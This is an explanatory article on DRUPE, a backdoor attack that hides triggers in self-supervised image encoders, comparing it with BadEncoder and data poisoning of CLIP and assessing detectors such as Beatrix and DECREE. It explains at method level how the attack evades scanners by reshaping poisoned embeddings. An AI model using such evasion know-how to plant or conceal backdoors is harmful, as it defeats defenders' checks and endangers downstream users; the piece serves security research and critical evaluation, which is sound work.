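# DRUPE: a backdoor attack that hides in the embeddings of self-supervised image encoders

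## Backdoored encoders and the two signals that exposed them

DRUPE is a backdoor attack on image encoders, the pretrained neural networks that turn pictures into numbers for other models to use. A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Tao, Wang and colleagues presented DRUPE in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Earlier attacks on encoders left two statistical traces in the encoder's output that existing detectors picked up, and DRUPE removes both.

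### Why one encoder matters to many users

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. In many of the DRUPE experiments, this vector has 512 numbers. An encoder is useful if it gives similar images similar vectors. Researchers usually measure how similar two vectors are with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

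Self-supervised learning produces such encoders from unlabelled images. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) explains how through SimCLR, a popular training algorithm. SimCLR takes a batch of images and makes two altered copies of each, using changes such as cropping and blurring. For each copy, it calculates how much of the total similarity to the rest of the batch comes from the other copy of the same image, and training increases this share. This brings the embeddings of copies of the same image closer together and moves those of different images apart. This approach is called contrastive learning. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, applies the same principle to images and text. It has an encoder for each, and training brings an image's embedding close to that of its caption.

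Training a good encoder takes far more data and computing power than most users have, so they download one and train a small model, the downstream classifier, on top of it with their own labelled images. CLIP's users can skip this training by using zero-shot classification. They write a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a truck", and assign each image to the class whose sentence has the embedding nearest to the image's.

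Recent encoders take this division of labour further. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of self-supervised encoders from Meta that perform well across many tasks while frozen, meaning that the user doesn't change the encoder's weights. The largest has 7 billion parameters. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), researchers attached a classifier of about 2.1 million parameters to this frozen model and trained only the classifier to read X-rays. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) uses the same approach for brain scans, with a smaller DINOv3 model.

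In such a system, the classifier gets nearly all its information about an image from the encoder. A compromised encoder can therefore affect every classifier built on it, however carefully each user collected the labelled data. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason encoders need better protection against backdoors.

### BadEncoder and the threat model

Tao and colleagues compared DRUPE with a baseline attack, BadEncoder, which Jia and colleagues presented at the same IEEE symposium in 2022. BadEncoder starts with a clean encoder and continues training it with three aims.

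The attacker's main aim is to make the encoder give poisoned samples embeddings close to those of the reference inputs. Poisoned samples are images with a trigger added, which in BadEncoder is a small patch such as a white square. Reference inputs are one or a few pictures of the class that the attacker wants the classifier to report. If that class is "truck", a downstream classifier that has learned to label embeddings near those of the reference inputs as trucks will also label a picture of a ship as a truck if the white square is added.

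The reference inputs must also keep roughly the embeddings that the clean encoder gave them. Otherwise, training could move their embeddings and those of the poisoned samples to a region that no classifier associates with trucks. Ordinary images must also keep their old embeddings, so that the encoder seems normal to the user.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the downstream classifier assigns to the target class, and benign accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on images without the trigger. When Jia and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of objects and animals, and attacked a classifier for the similar STL-10 set, the success rate was 99.73%. Benign accuracy was 76.18%, compared with 76.14% for the clean encoder. When they removed the aim for the reference inputs, the success rate fell to 59.15%. When they removed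 the aim for ordinary images, benign accuracy fell to about 50%. The success rate also fell, to 9.09%, because the classifier on the damaged encoder no longer recognised the reference truck as a truck.

A weakness of the attack is that it depends on the victim's classifier placing at least one reference input in the right class, and the attacker never sees that classifier. With each of three truck photographs from the internet as the only reference input, the attack's success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. With all three together, the rate was 99.24%.

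One encoder can also carry several backdoors. When each task used a square of a different colour and in a different position, the attack on a single encoder had success rates of 93.35% on traffic signs and 100% on both house-number digits and STL-10. The attack also worked on published models, with success rates of at least 98.9% on an encoder that Google had trained on the large ImageNet collection, and above 99% on CLIP, both with and without a trained downstream classifier.

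Tao and colleagues adopt BadEncoder's threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. The attacker has a clean encoder and controls the training that turns it into a backdoored one. The attacker also has unlabelled images and only a few pictures of the target class, but sees neither the downstream task's data nor its classifier and cannot interfere with its training. The attacker could be a dishonest provider or a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. Jia and colleagues note that the attack matters only to people who take their encoder from an untrusted source. Someone must also get the patch onto an image that the victim's system will process, which is easier when the system takes images from a public upload form than from a hospital scanner.

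An attacker can also backdoor an encoder without controlling its training. *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on defences, separates attacks like BadEncoder, in which the attacker fully controls training, from data poisoning, in which the attacker only adds bad examples to the training set. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, used data poisoning against CLIP-type models. They added a patch to varied images and paired them with captions for the class they wanted. Changing 0.01% of a dataset of 3 million captioned images, about 300 examples, gave a success rate of roughly 50% in zero-shot classification. They again targeted the image encoder, and they too had no control over what users did with it afterwards.

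### What the embeddings gave away

A BadEncoder backdoor is hard to detect from accuracy alone, but the embeddings of triggered images reveal it. Tao and colleagues compared the embeddings that an encoder backdoored with BadEncoder produced for clean and poisoned images.

They measured the gap between clean and poisoned embeddings with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least effort needed to move one cloud of points onto another. The distance was 0.1073, about 14 times the 0.0075 between two random subsets of clean images, so the poisoned samples lay well outside the region that ordinary images occupy. The poisoned embeddings also had unusually large values, above 1.0, in a few of their 512 dimensions, while clean embeddings stayed below 1.0 in almost every dimension. Part of the reason may be that BadEncoder's training compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures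 direction and ignores length, so its main objective doesn't keep the values at a normal size.

The poisoned samples were also nearly identical to one another. Their average pairwise cosine similarity was 0.99, compared with 0.27 for clean images. The high similarity follows fairly directly from the attack's design, which pulls every triggered image, whatever it shows, towards the same few reference inputs.

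Backdoor training, rather than the shared white patch, is the main cause of the high similarity between triggered images. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) report in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that adding the trigger to 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images raised their pairwise similarity from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean encoder, and from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored one. The effect is not limited to BadEncoder. Carlini and Terzis had already found a similarity of 0.78 between triggered images on a model they had poisoned, compared with about 0.1 between ordinary images. They used this gap as a low-compute measure of how well a model had learned a backdoor.

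### Beatrix: screening images for abnormal features

A defender who is already running an encoder can use input screening, which tests each incoming image for signs that it activates a backdoor. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents one such method, Beatrix, which was designed mainly for ordinary classifiers with triggers that change from image to image but also works on embeddings.

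Beatrix measures how strong each feature is and how features occur together. It multiplies the network's internal features for an image with one another to get a table of products called a Gram matrix. It then repeats the calculation with the features raised to higher powers, so unusually strong activations stand out more. Ma and colleagues found that powers up to the fourth were enough.

The defender first does this for a small set of clean images, 30 per class in the main experiments. For each entry in the table, Beatrix records the median and the typical distance from the median, two statistics that a few odd images barely change. Together they define the entry's normal range. For a new image, an entry inside its range counts as zero, and an entry outside counts more the further out it is. The image's deviation is the average over all entries. The defender uses clean images to set the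 alarm threshold, for instance so that 95% of them fall below it.

Beatrix directly tests whether embeddings lie outside the clean distribution. Using the released BadEncoder models, Ma and colleagues caught 99.8% of triggered images on the ImageNet encoder and 100% on CLIP, with false alarms on 1% of clean images. The defender needs access to the features and some clean images, but does not need to know what the trigger looks like. However, Beatrix can detect an attack only once a triggered image arrives.

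### DECREE: scanning the encoder itself

Encoder scanning tries to detect a backdoor in an encoder before anyone uses it. Scanners already existed for ordinary classifiers. Neural Cleanse, for example, checks each class for a small patch that makes the classifier assign all other images to that class. It can't scan an encoder directly because an encoder has no classes. Feng and colleagues showed that scanning a downstream classifier instead can easily miss the backdoor. They planted a backdoor aimed at the digit "one" and built three classifiers on the encoder. Neural Cleanse flagged the digit classifier, which had an anomaly score of 2.18 against an alarm level of 2, but passed the classifiers for traffic signs and STL-10, which scored 1.49 and 1.23. A defender would have had to guess the attacker's target task to catch the backdoor this way, and in zero-shot use there is no downstream classifier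 to scan.

Feng and colleagues built DECREE to work without labels or a known target. It relies on the near-identity of poisoned embeddings:

1. DECREE takes a set of clean images, either a small part of the encoder's training data or a substitute set, and starts from a random patch.
2. It puts the same patch on all the images, runs them through the encoder and computes their pairwise similarity.
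3. It adjusts the patch to make the embeddings more alike, while shrinking the patch as far as it can. The average similarity has to stay above 0.99.
4. It compares the size of the final patch with that of the whole image and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 10%.

A large enough patch makes any encoder produce similar embeddings for different images, because it covers up what distinguishes them. A small patch is enough on a backdoored encoder, because training has already taught it to map all images with the trigger into a tight cluster. When Tao and colleagues ran DECREE on a BadEncoder model, it recovered a patch of size 13.55 that resembled the real trigger but was in a different position. The smallest patch it found on a clean encoder had size 168.82. Size is a sum over pixels, with a half-transparent pixel counting as half. If the images were 32 by 32 pixels, as in CIFAR-10, the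 two patches amount to roughly 1% and 16% of the image, which are on either side of the threshold.

Feng and colleagues evaluated DECREE on 444 encoders, 111 of them clean and 333 backdoored with either BadEncoder or the method of Carlini and Terzis. DECREE caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds on the CIFAR-10 encoders used for timing. These results are very good, but the triggers were all fixed patches, and every BadEncoder model in the test had an attack success rate of at least 99%. In additional tests, DECREE could miss attacks whose trigger spreads over the whole image.

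All three misses came from one setting, in which the attacker had tied the trigger to a range of captions for the digit "one" instead of to a single picture. Feng and colleagues explain that several targets leave the poisoned embeddings less tightly packed. They also tried to evade their own scanner, DECREE, by training an encoder to keep triggered images dissimilar from one another. The recovered patch grew to 14% of the image and the encoder passed, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9% because pushing the poisoned samples apart also pushed them away from the target. They concluded that an attacker would struggle to evade DECREE and keep a high success rate. Five of the six people who wrote DRUPE had worked on the DECREE paper.

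## How DRUPE reshapes the embeddings, and why a scanner should miss it

When Feng and colleagues tried to evade their own scanner by pushing the poisoned samples apart, the attack's success rate fell by almost a third. DRUPE controls where the poisoned embeddings lie as well as how far apart they are. One part of its training moves them into the region that ordinary images occupy. Another part spreads them out there, but only within the target class's area.

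### Measuring the gap between two sets of embeddings

BadEncoder gave poisoned embeddings a few unusually large values. Tao and colleagues first tried a simpler correction, training an encoder to keep the length of poisoned embeddings close to that of clean ones. This shrank the large values, but it also shrank the values in clean embeddings, and a few outliers still stood out. They concluded that they had to compare the distributions of poisoned and clean embeddings as a whole.

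DRUPE uses the sliced-Wasserstein distance for this, because it takes less computation than the ordinary Wasserstein distance. Computing the ordinary distance means finding the pairing of clean and poisoned points that needs the least movement. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) explains two drawbacks. The traditional exact method takes time that grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of points. The estimate also improves slowly as the sample grows, especially when there are many dimensions. With 512 numbers per embedding, doubling the number of images lowers the bound on the error by only about 0.1%.

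Both problems largely disappear in one dimension, where sorting gives the best pairing. The smallest clean value goes with the smallest poisoned value, the next smallest with the next, and so on. The sliced version therefore picks a random direction and reduces each embedding to one number, its position along that direction. It sorts and pairs these numbers, then repeats the process for many directions. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes this as replacing one high-dimensional comparison with an average of one-dimensional ones. For *n* clean and *n* poisoned embeddings and *S* directions, the distance is

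$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c^{s}_{(i)}-p^{s}_{(i)}\right)^{2}}$$

Here $c^{s}_{(i)}$ and $p^{s}_{(i)}$ are the *i*-th smallest clean and poisoned values along direction *s*. *Distribution Steering via Sliced Optimal Transport Control* (2026) gives the general form, which averages over all directions and also covers continuous distributions.

For example, suppose four clean points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction, and four poisoned points all lie at 6. The gaps between the pairs are 6, 5, 4 and 3. Their squares average 21.5, so the measure is the square root of that, 4.64.

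### Why the attack divides by the clean spread

Training the encoder to minimize this distance would not necessarily hide the poisoned points, because the encoder can reduce the distance just by shrinking every value. If it halves them all, the clean points move to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and the poisoned points to 3. The distance falls to 2.32, but the poisoned points stand out as much as before.

*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) had already used the same arithmetic deliberately, to evade a defence that removes the neurons whose average activity differs most between clean and poisoned images. The attack scaled down the activity of the neurons that carried the backdoor. This shrank the absolute differences in proportion, so the defence removed other neurons first.

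Directly minimising the distance between poisoned and clean embeddings doesn't work for the attacker in an encoder. Tao and colleagues found that it pulled the clean embeddings closer together, which left the poisoned ones relatively far away. Reducing the distance further also made the encoder worse at its normal tasks.

DRUPE therefore divides the distance by the spread of the clean embeddings, which gives the relative distributional distance. In the example, the clean points have a standard deviation of 1.12, so the ratio is 4.15. Halving all the points reduces the standard deviation to 0.56 but leaves the ratio at 4.15. Since shrinking everything no longer helps, the encoder can lower the ratio only by changing where the poisoned points lie relative to the clean ones.

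During training, the attack measures the spread of the clean embeddings with kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a distribution from a limited sample. It places a small bell curve on each clean embedding and adds the curves to get a smooth estimate of where clean embeddings tend to lie. Tao and colleagues call the variance of this estimate the tightness of the clean distribution, and the attack divides by its square root. The width of the bell curves adds to the variance, but the example ignores this.

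Tao and colleagues describe this step as keeping the tightness unchanged, but division alone only removes the reward for shrinking the clean embeddings. A separate term, described below, has to hold them in place.

A low ratio does not remove the signal that DECREE uses. If all four poisoned points move to 1.5, the middle of the clean range, the ratio falls to 1.0. An outlier detector would no longer flag any of them, but the four points would still be identical.

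The ratio could fall to zero only if the poisoned embeddings had the same distribution as the clean ones. They would then be scattered over every class, and the downstream classifier would no longer assign them all to the attacker's target. Suppose the target class in the example spans 2 to 3. Poisoned points at 2, 2, 3 and 3 are inside it and partly spread out, but their ratio is 1.10, slightly worse than for four identical points at 1.5. Lowering the ratio therefore doesn't necessarily spread the poisoned embeddings out within the target class, as the attacker needs, so DRUPE needs a separate objective for that.

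### Spreading the poisoned embeddings inside the target class

An attacker with every image of the target class could match each poisoned sample to a different image, and the poisoned samples would be hard to tell apart from the target class. In practice the attacker has only a few reference inputs, three in most of the DRUPE experiments. Tao and colleagues argue that BadEncoder also pulls the reference inputs together, because training can pull the same poisoned sample towards one reference input and later towards another. The poisoned samples and reference inputs then cluster in one small part of the target class.

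The researchers considered giving each poisoned sample a fixed reference input from the start, but rejected this because the result would depend too much on the initial choice, and the attacker doesn't know how the real target class is distributed. Another option was to generate new pictures of the class, but an image generator mostly produces images like those it was trained on. A specialised class such as medical X-rays may have no suitable generator, and training one takes a lot of data and computing power.

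DRUPE makes altered copies of the reference inputs by cropping them and changing their colours. A clean encoder's embeddings of these copies approximate the target class's region. The backdoored encoder must match those embeddings while keeping the embeddings of copies from different reference inputs apart. These two requirements can conflict, so the match only has to be approximate.

Training then pulls each poisoned sample towards the nearest copy. Any copy would work for the attack, but a shorter move changes the encoder less and so does less damage to its normal behaviour. Training also makes the poisoned samples dissimilar to one another, so that they don't all settle around a few copies.

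The poisoned embeddings therefore spread out but stay within the target-class region. DRUPE gives the poisoned samples many acceptable positions, whereas the failed evasion attempt by Feng and colleagues had a single target. Some extra similarity among the poisoned embeddings should remain even if the attack works perfectly because, as Feng and colleagues observed, images of one class tend to cluster in an encoder's output while images of different classes scatter.

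The copies may not cover the whole target class, although Tao and colleagues suggest they do. Self-supervised training rewards an encoder for giving similar embeddings to copies made in nearly this way, so the copies' embeddings should be close to the original's. Copies of three truck photographs would then cover three small patches of the truck region, with little in between. Whether a scanner can find the backdoor depends partly on how far the poisoned samples spread around each reference input.

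The last two terms in the training objective resemble parts of BadEncoder. One is the pull towards the nearest copy, which makes the attack succeed. The other preserves the encoder's normal function by keeping ordinary images near their old embeddings.

### What earlier hidden backdoors left out

Before DRUPE, Tan and Shokri had already made poisoned and clean images look alike inside ordinary classifiers, using a method that later papers call AdvEmbed. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell from the classifier's internal features whether an image carried the trigger. At the same time, they trained the classifier to label images as the attacker wanted and to make the discriminator fail. When the discriminator can only guess, other detectors that look for differences in those features should also struggle.

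AdvEmbed worked well against the defences of its time. One of them removes training images with unusual internal features and then retrains the classifier. On CIFAR-10, this defence cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate to 1.5%, but AdvEmbed's was still 97.3%.

The Wasserstein Backdoor (WB) attack replaces the discriminator with the sliced-Wasserstein distance. In *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, Doan, Lao and Li (2021) trained a generator that adds faint noise to each image as the trigger. They penalised the generator whenever the internal features of poisoned images were distributed differently from those of clean images. The goal was to hide the backdoor both from people viewing the images and from detectors that analyse the features.

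Both attacks address the gap between clean and poisoned features, but not how similar the poisoned samples are to one another. That similarity matters less in a classifier, where images of one class are supposed to end up close together, but in an encoder DECREE can use it to detect the backdoor. Tao and colleagues adapted both attacks to encoders and report that DECREE caught them.

The reviewers for the IEEE symposium listed DRUPE's resemblance to AdvEmbed among their concerns. Tao and colleagues replied by pointing to the concentration problem and added that a discriminator requires extra computation and is often hard to train. The reply is fair regarding the aim of spreading out the poisoned samples, but the idea of moving them into the clean distribution, and even the distance used to do it, came from earlier work.

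In the WB paper, Doan and colleagues warn that a reliable estimate of that distance can take thousands of random directions, because many of them reveal nothing about the difference between two sets. In their test on handwritten digits, random directions underestimated the distance. They got a larger and steadier estimate by using the directions in the classifier's output layer, one per class. An encoder has no such layer, and DRUPE uses random directions.

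Tao and colleagues use essentially the same ratio to train the attack and to report how well it hides, so the score could be low even if a gap remains in a few directions. Tests with independent detectors are better evidence.

### The argument that random scanning will fail

On a DRUPE encoder, even the real trigger should not produce the near-identical embeddings that DECREE looks for, because DRUPE maps different triggered images toward the embeddings of different reference inputs. If the triggered images formed three equal clusters, with a similarity of 1 within each and 0.3 between them, the average similarity over a random set would be about 0.53, far below the 0.99 that DECREE requires.

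Tao and colleagues acknowledge that triggered images near the same reference input may still be very similar, so a defender who happened to scan only images from one cluster could recover the trigger. They calculate how likely this is for a defender who knows the number of reference inputs, *k*, but not which pictures the attacker used or which class is the target.

They assume that the defender's *n* images divide equally among the *k* clusters, and that DECREE needs *m* images from the same cluster. The first image can belong to any cluster, and each of the others must match it:

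$$P=\prod_{j=1}^{m-1}\frac{n/k-j}{n-j}\approx\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{m-1}$$

The approximation holds when each cluster is much larger than *m*. DECREE can compare as few as two images, but a patch that makes so few look alike is easy to find even without a backdoor. Tao and colleagues estimate from experience that *m* is about 15. With three reference inputs, the chance is then about 2 in 10 million.

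The weak point is the assumption that every image must come from the same cluster. Tao and colleagues tested this by giving DECREE sets of images in which a chosen share came from one cluster and the rest were random clean images. They used ten backdoored and ten clean encoders. DECREE caught none of the backdoored encoders when the share was 20% or 40%, two at 60%, and nine at 80%. It flagged none of the clean encoders at any share.

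A scan can therefore succeed even if its image set includes some images from other clusters. The result also shows that the clusters exist and that the attack did not fully spread out the poisoned samples around each reference input.

If 12 images out of 15 are enough, the chance per random draw is about 0.09% (own calculation, not the paper's), which is about 4,000 times the published estimate. But some of the random images in the mixed sets would have belonged to the main cluster by chance, which raises the cluster's share in the "80%" sets to about 87%, or 13 images in 15. If 13 are needed, the chance falls to about 0.009%.

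The size of the set matters even more, because a large random set is much less likely than a small one to come mostly from one cluster. Tao and colleagues report the mixed-set results as percentages, and if the same 80% means 24 images out of 30, the chance falls to about 6 in 10 million. The less strict rule helps a defender only if DECREE works reliably on very small sets.

Unequal clusters would help the defender. DRUPE sends each poisoned sample to its nearest copy, which doesn't ensure that each reference input gets a third of the samples. If one received 60%, all 15 samples in a random set would fall in its cluster about 0.05% of the time, meeting even the original strict requirement.

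### Drawing again and again

A defender can also scan the same encoder many times with different random images. At the 15 to 20 seconds per scan that Feng and colleagues measured on small encoders, 1,000 scans would take four to six hours. If each scan has a 0.09% chance of drawing suitable images, the probability that at least one does is about 57%. About 3,500 scans would raise it to 95% and take less than a day. If the chance is instead the published estimate of 2 in 10 million, reaching 50% would require more than 3 million scans, which would take one and a half to just over two years of computing.

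False alarms could make this strategy useless. Feng and colleagues had two false alarms among 111 clean encoders, a rate of 1.8% per scan. If every new draw carried the same independent risk, 1,000 scans of a clean encoder would produce about 18 false alarms. A backdoored encoder would produce about the same number, plus perhaps one real detection. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 2% over 1,000 scans, the rate per scan would have to be about 2 in 100,000.

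The true risk could be lower or higher than this. Both false alarms came from the same group of 30 small encoders, so they may reflect something unusual about those two models that would show up in every scan of them. Repeated scans would then add few new errors. Using sets of only 15 images raises the risk, because a patch can more easily fit a few pictures by accident. The mixed-set experiment produced no false alarms, but it included only ten clean encoders, too few to establish a rate as low as 2 in 100,000.

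A defender could test each suspicious patch on new images. A patch that works like the real trigger should still pull the embeddings of a large group of these images together, while one that fits only its original 15 images should have little effect. This test would take little compute compared with the search itself.

A defender could avoid much of the search by choosing the images better, but the obvious method, clustering them by their embeddings, worked poorly. Tao and colleagues gave a defender the exact number of reference inputs, grouped clean images into three clusters, and ran DECREE on each. It classified only 60% of the encoders correctly, where guessing would give 50%, probably because an image's embedding without the trigger doesn't reliably predict which reference input it will end up near once the trigger is added.

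## What the authors' experiments showed

Tao and colleagues tested DRUPE on encoders they pretrained on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet. They attacked three downstream tasks per pretraining set, drawn from traffic signs, house numbers, STL-10 and CIFAR-10, for a total of nine encoder-task pairs. Nearly all the encoders were ResNets, a long-established type of image network, trained with SimCLR. DRUPE used the same triggers and reference inputs as BadEncoder. The researchers had to make their own adaptation of the WB attack for encoders, so its results depend partly on the quality of that adaptation.

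### Attack strength and the two signals

| Average over nine pairs | BadEncoder | WB attack | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.01% | 95.44% | 97.65% |
| Benign accuracy | 81.31% | 80.20% | 80.52% |
| Pairwise similarity, poisoned images | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Pairwise similarity, clean images | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Relative distributional distance | 12.27 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

DRUPE's success rate was 1.4 percentage points below BadEncoder's on average. The gap reached 3.2 points on the encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 but nearly disappeared on ImageNet, where DRUPE did slightly better than BadEncoder on two of the three tasks.

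Classifiers on clean encoders averaged 76.18% accuracy, lower than under any of the three attacks, because of the house-number tasks. Many of the house-number pictures contain distracting extra digits, and the additional training that plants a backdoor happens to give the encoder better features for these pictures. Jia and colleagues had seen the same effect with BadEncoder. Without the house-number tasks, average accuracy is 82.26% with clean encoders and 81.50% with DRUPE (own calculation), a drop of about 0.8 points that few users would notice.

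DRUPE greatly reduced both statistical traces. On the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet encoders, poisoned images were still a little more alike than clean ones, with similarity scores 0.08 to 0.13 higher. On the STL-10 encoders, the scores for poisoned and clean images were almost equal.

The similarity figures also roughly indicate how far the poisoned samples spread around each reference input. On the CIFAR-10 encoder attacked through traffic signs, the average similarity was 0.34 between poisoned samples and 0.23 between clean images. If the poisoned samples formed three equal clusters, and samples from different clusters were only as similar as clean images, the average similarity within a cluster would be about 0.56 (own calculation), well above the clean figure but far below BadEncoder's 0.99.

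The relative distributional distance was below 1 for all nine pairs, which Tao and colleagues take to mean that the poisoned and clean embeddings are indistinguishable. But they do not report this measure for two sets of clean images, so it is hard to tell how close 0.77 is to a perfect match.

The authors compared DRUPE with AdvEmbed, the attack by Tan and Shokri, on traffic signs only. DRUPE had a higher success rate (97.22% versus 94.88%), a lower poisoned similarity (0.34 versus 0.98) and a lower distance (0.92 versus 2.67).

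### What the detectors caught

To test DECREE, Tao and colleagues used ten backdoored and ten clean encoders for each attack. They pretrained them all on CIFAR-10 and used traffic signs as the downstream task, with "priority sign" as the target class. To test Beatrix, they used 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean images per encoder, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Attack | Encoders DECREE caught | Beatrix accuracy, CIFAR-10 encoder | Beatrix accuracy, STL-10 encoder |
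|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 10 of 10 | 96.95% | 97.20% |
| WB attack | 10 of 10 | 53.20% | 50.95% |
| AdvEmbed | 10 of 10 | 47.40% | 50.35% |
| DRUPE | 0 of 10 | 51.65% | 49.55% |

DECREE also detected all ten encoders backdoored with Carlini and Terzis's data-poisoning attack, and Beatrix reached 90.40% accuracy on that attack with an ImageNet encoder. DECREE produced no false positives in any of these tests.

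The WB attack and AdvEmbed had already evaded Beatrix before DRUPE did. AdvEmbed did so even better than DRUPE on the CIFAR-10 encoder, where Beatrix flagged none of its 1,000 poisoned images but 52 of the clean ones, so the poisoned images looked more normal than the clean ones. DRUPE was slightly detectable on the same dataset, where Beatrix flagged 80 poisoned images and 47 clean ones. The difference is probably not chance, but a defender could do little with a detector that misses 92% of poisoned images. DRUPE was no longer detectable on STL-10, where Beatrix flagged 35 poisoned images and 44 clean ones.

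DRUPE's new result was evading DECREE while keeping a high attack success rate, about 97%. Feng and colleagues had tried a mild version of their own evasion attack, which kept a success rate of 93.60%, but the recovered patch covered only 8.4% of the image and DECREE still caught it. A stronger version evaded DECREE but cut the success rate to 69.90%, and an even stronger one cut it to 31%.

A drop from ten detections to none is very unlikely to be luck, so ten encoders are enough to show that DRUPE is much harder for DECREE to detect than BadEncoder. But ten are too few to show that DECREE never detects DRUPE. If it caught 26% of DRUPE encoders, it would still miss ten in a row about one time in 20 (own calculation), so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the detection rate is about 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this kind of bound for early medical trials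 in which no patient has a side effect. The same bound applies to the false-alarm rate on ten clean encoders.

Even this bound applies only to encoders like the ten in the test, which shared a pretraining set, a downstream task and a target class. Tao and colleagues did not report DECREE scans of the ImageNet encoders from the main comparison, where the similarity between poisoned images was highest, at 0.42 to 0.46.

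They also report only how many encoders DECREE flagged, not the sizes of the patches it recovered. Without the sizes, readers can't tell whether DRUPE removed the difference in patch size between backdoored and clean encoders or only pushed the backdoored encoders' patches above DECREE's 10% threshold. If DRUPE encoders typically gave patches of 12% of the image and clean encoders gave 16%, a defender could separate them by raising the threshold. Feng and colleagues saw something similar with the caption-based attacks that DECREE partly missed, where a slightly higher threshold would have separated the backdoored encoders from the clean ones.

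### Which part of the attack defeats which detector

Tao and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. In the first, they kept the objective that moves poisoned embeddings into the clean region and replaced the rest of the training with BadEncoder's. The similarity between poisoned images rose back to 0.98 or 0.99 on all three tasks, and DECREE again detected every backdoored encoder. DRUPE therefore evades DECREE by spreading out the poisoned samples.

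The spreading objectives also had almost no effect on the attack's success rate. On traffic signs, it was 97.22% with them and 97.16% without them. On the other two tasks, it changed by about half a point, rising on one and falling on the other. The evasion attempt by Feng and colleagues had lowered the success rate by 30 points, so these results support the design argument behind DRUPE. They also suggest that the small loss compared with BadEncoder comes mainly from moving the embeddings into the clean region.

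The ablation of the distance objective is harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues report that without this objective, distances are 10.60 to 13.59 and Beatrix's detection accuracy rises from 51.65% to 95.95%. But their accuracy, success rate and distance figures for the reduced attack are identical to BadEncoder's on all three tasks, so the reduced attack seems to be BadEncoder itself, which also lacks the spreading objectives. The WB attack is better evidence that the distance objective defeats Beatrix, because it reduces the distance and leaves the poisoned samples tightly packed, yet still evades Beatrix.

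Tao and colleagues had first tried a simpler correction, limiting the length of poisoned embeddings. It only reduced the distance to between 4.60 and 7.18, but that was enough to evade Beatrix. A detector can therefore miss poisoned embeddings that are still far from matching the clean ones.

The researchers also built a scanner called DECREE-Wass to check for outliers another way. Like DECREE, it looks for a small patch that makes embeddings alike, but the patch must also move them away from those of clean images, to at least twice the distance between two clusters of clean images. DECREE-Wass detected all ten BadEncoder encoders, nine of ten with the WB attack, nine of ten with the length limit, and none with DRUPE. It raised no false alarms.

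The DECREE-Wass result adds only limited evidence, because the scanner places an extra requirement on the patch and so is unlikely to catch an encoder that plain DECREE misses. On the WB attack, it caught one fewer encoder than plain DECREE. A scanner that looked only for outliers, without requiring the embeddings to be similar, would have been a more independent test of whether DRUPE's poisoned samples lie inside the clean distribution.

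### Defenders who know how DRUPE works

Running DECREE on clusters of clean images did little better than guessing. Tao and colleagues also tested whether the attack changes how clean images cluster. They sorted the images into three groups and measured how well separated the groups were using the silhouette score, which runs from -1 to 1. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Backdoored encoders averaged 0.112 and clean ones 0.108, so ordinary images do not seem to gather around the reference inputs.

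Another defence changed how DECREE compares embeddings. DRUPE makes the directions of poisoned embeddings differ, but their endpoints might still be close together. The modified scanner therefore looked for a patch that reduces the straight-line distance between embeddings. It was right for 10 of 20 encoders, which is no better than guessing.

The paper reports no tests of the modified scanner or the clustering defences on BadEncoder, so they may be weak detectors. The attack's designers also chose and built all of these defences, and someone whose main aim was to catch DRUPE might have put more effort into them.

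The researchers also used Neural Cleanse, the older scanner for classifiers, on a traffic-sign classifier built on a DRUPE encoder. The classifier's anomaly score was 1.84, just below the alarm level of 2. This result comes from a single classifier and is weak evidence about DRUPE in particular, since Jia and colleagues had found that a traffic-sign classifier with an ordinary BadEncoder backdoor also passed, with a score of 1.94.

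PatchCleanser, a defence that tries to guarantee the right answer whatever a small patch contains, could not do so for any image. A classifier can still be right without this guarantee, so the attack did not necessarily succeed on every image.

Tao and colleagues suggest that training encoders to resist changes to a few pixels might reduce the threat, though it would probably lower accuracy somewhat. They did not test this.

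### Where the attack weakens

DRUPE is much less effective if the user retrains the whole model. In most of the experiments, the user trained only the classifier. When Tao and colleagues trained the encoder along with the classifier on STL-10, the attack success rate fell from 96.72% to 48.55%, while benign accuracy rose from 74.43% to 76.18%. A backdoor that works about half the time is still serious. Tao and colleagues reply that few users have the computing power to retrain a modern encoder, and that people who use CLIP for zero-shot classification do no training at all. That is a fair answer for the largest encoders, but a user could easily retrain the small ones used in most of these experiments. The paper gives no matching figure for BadEncoder, so it is unclear whether hiding the backdoor also makes it easier to weaken by retraining.

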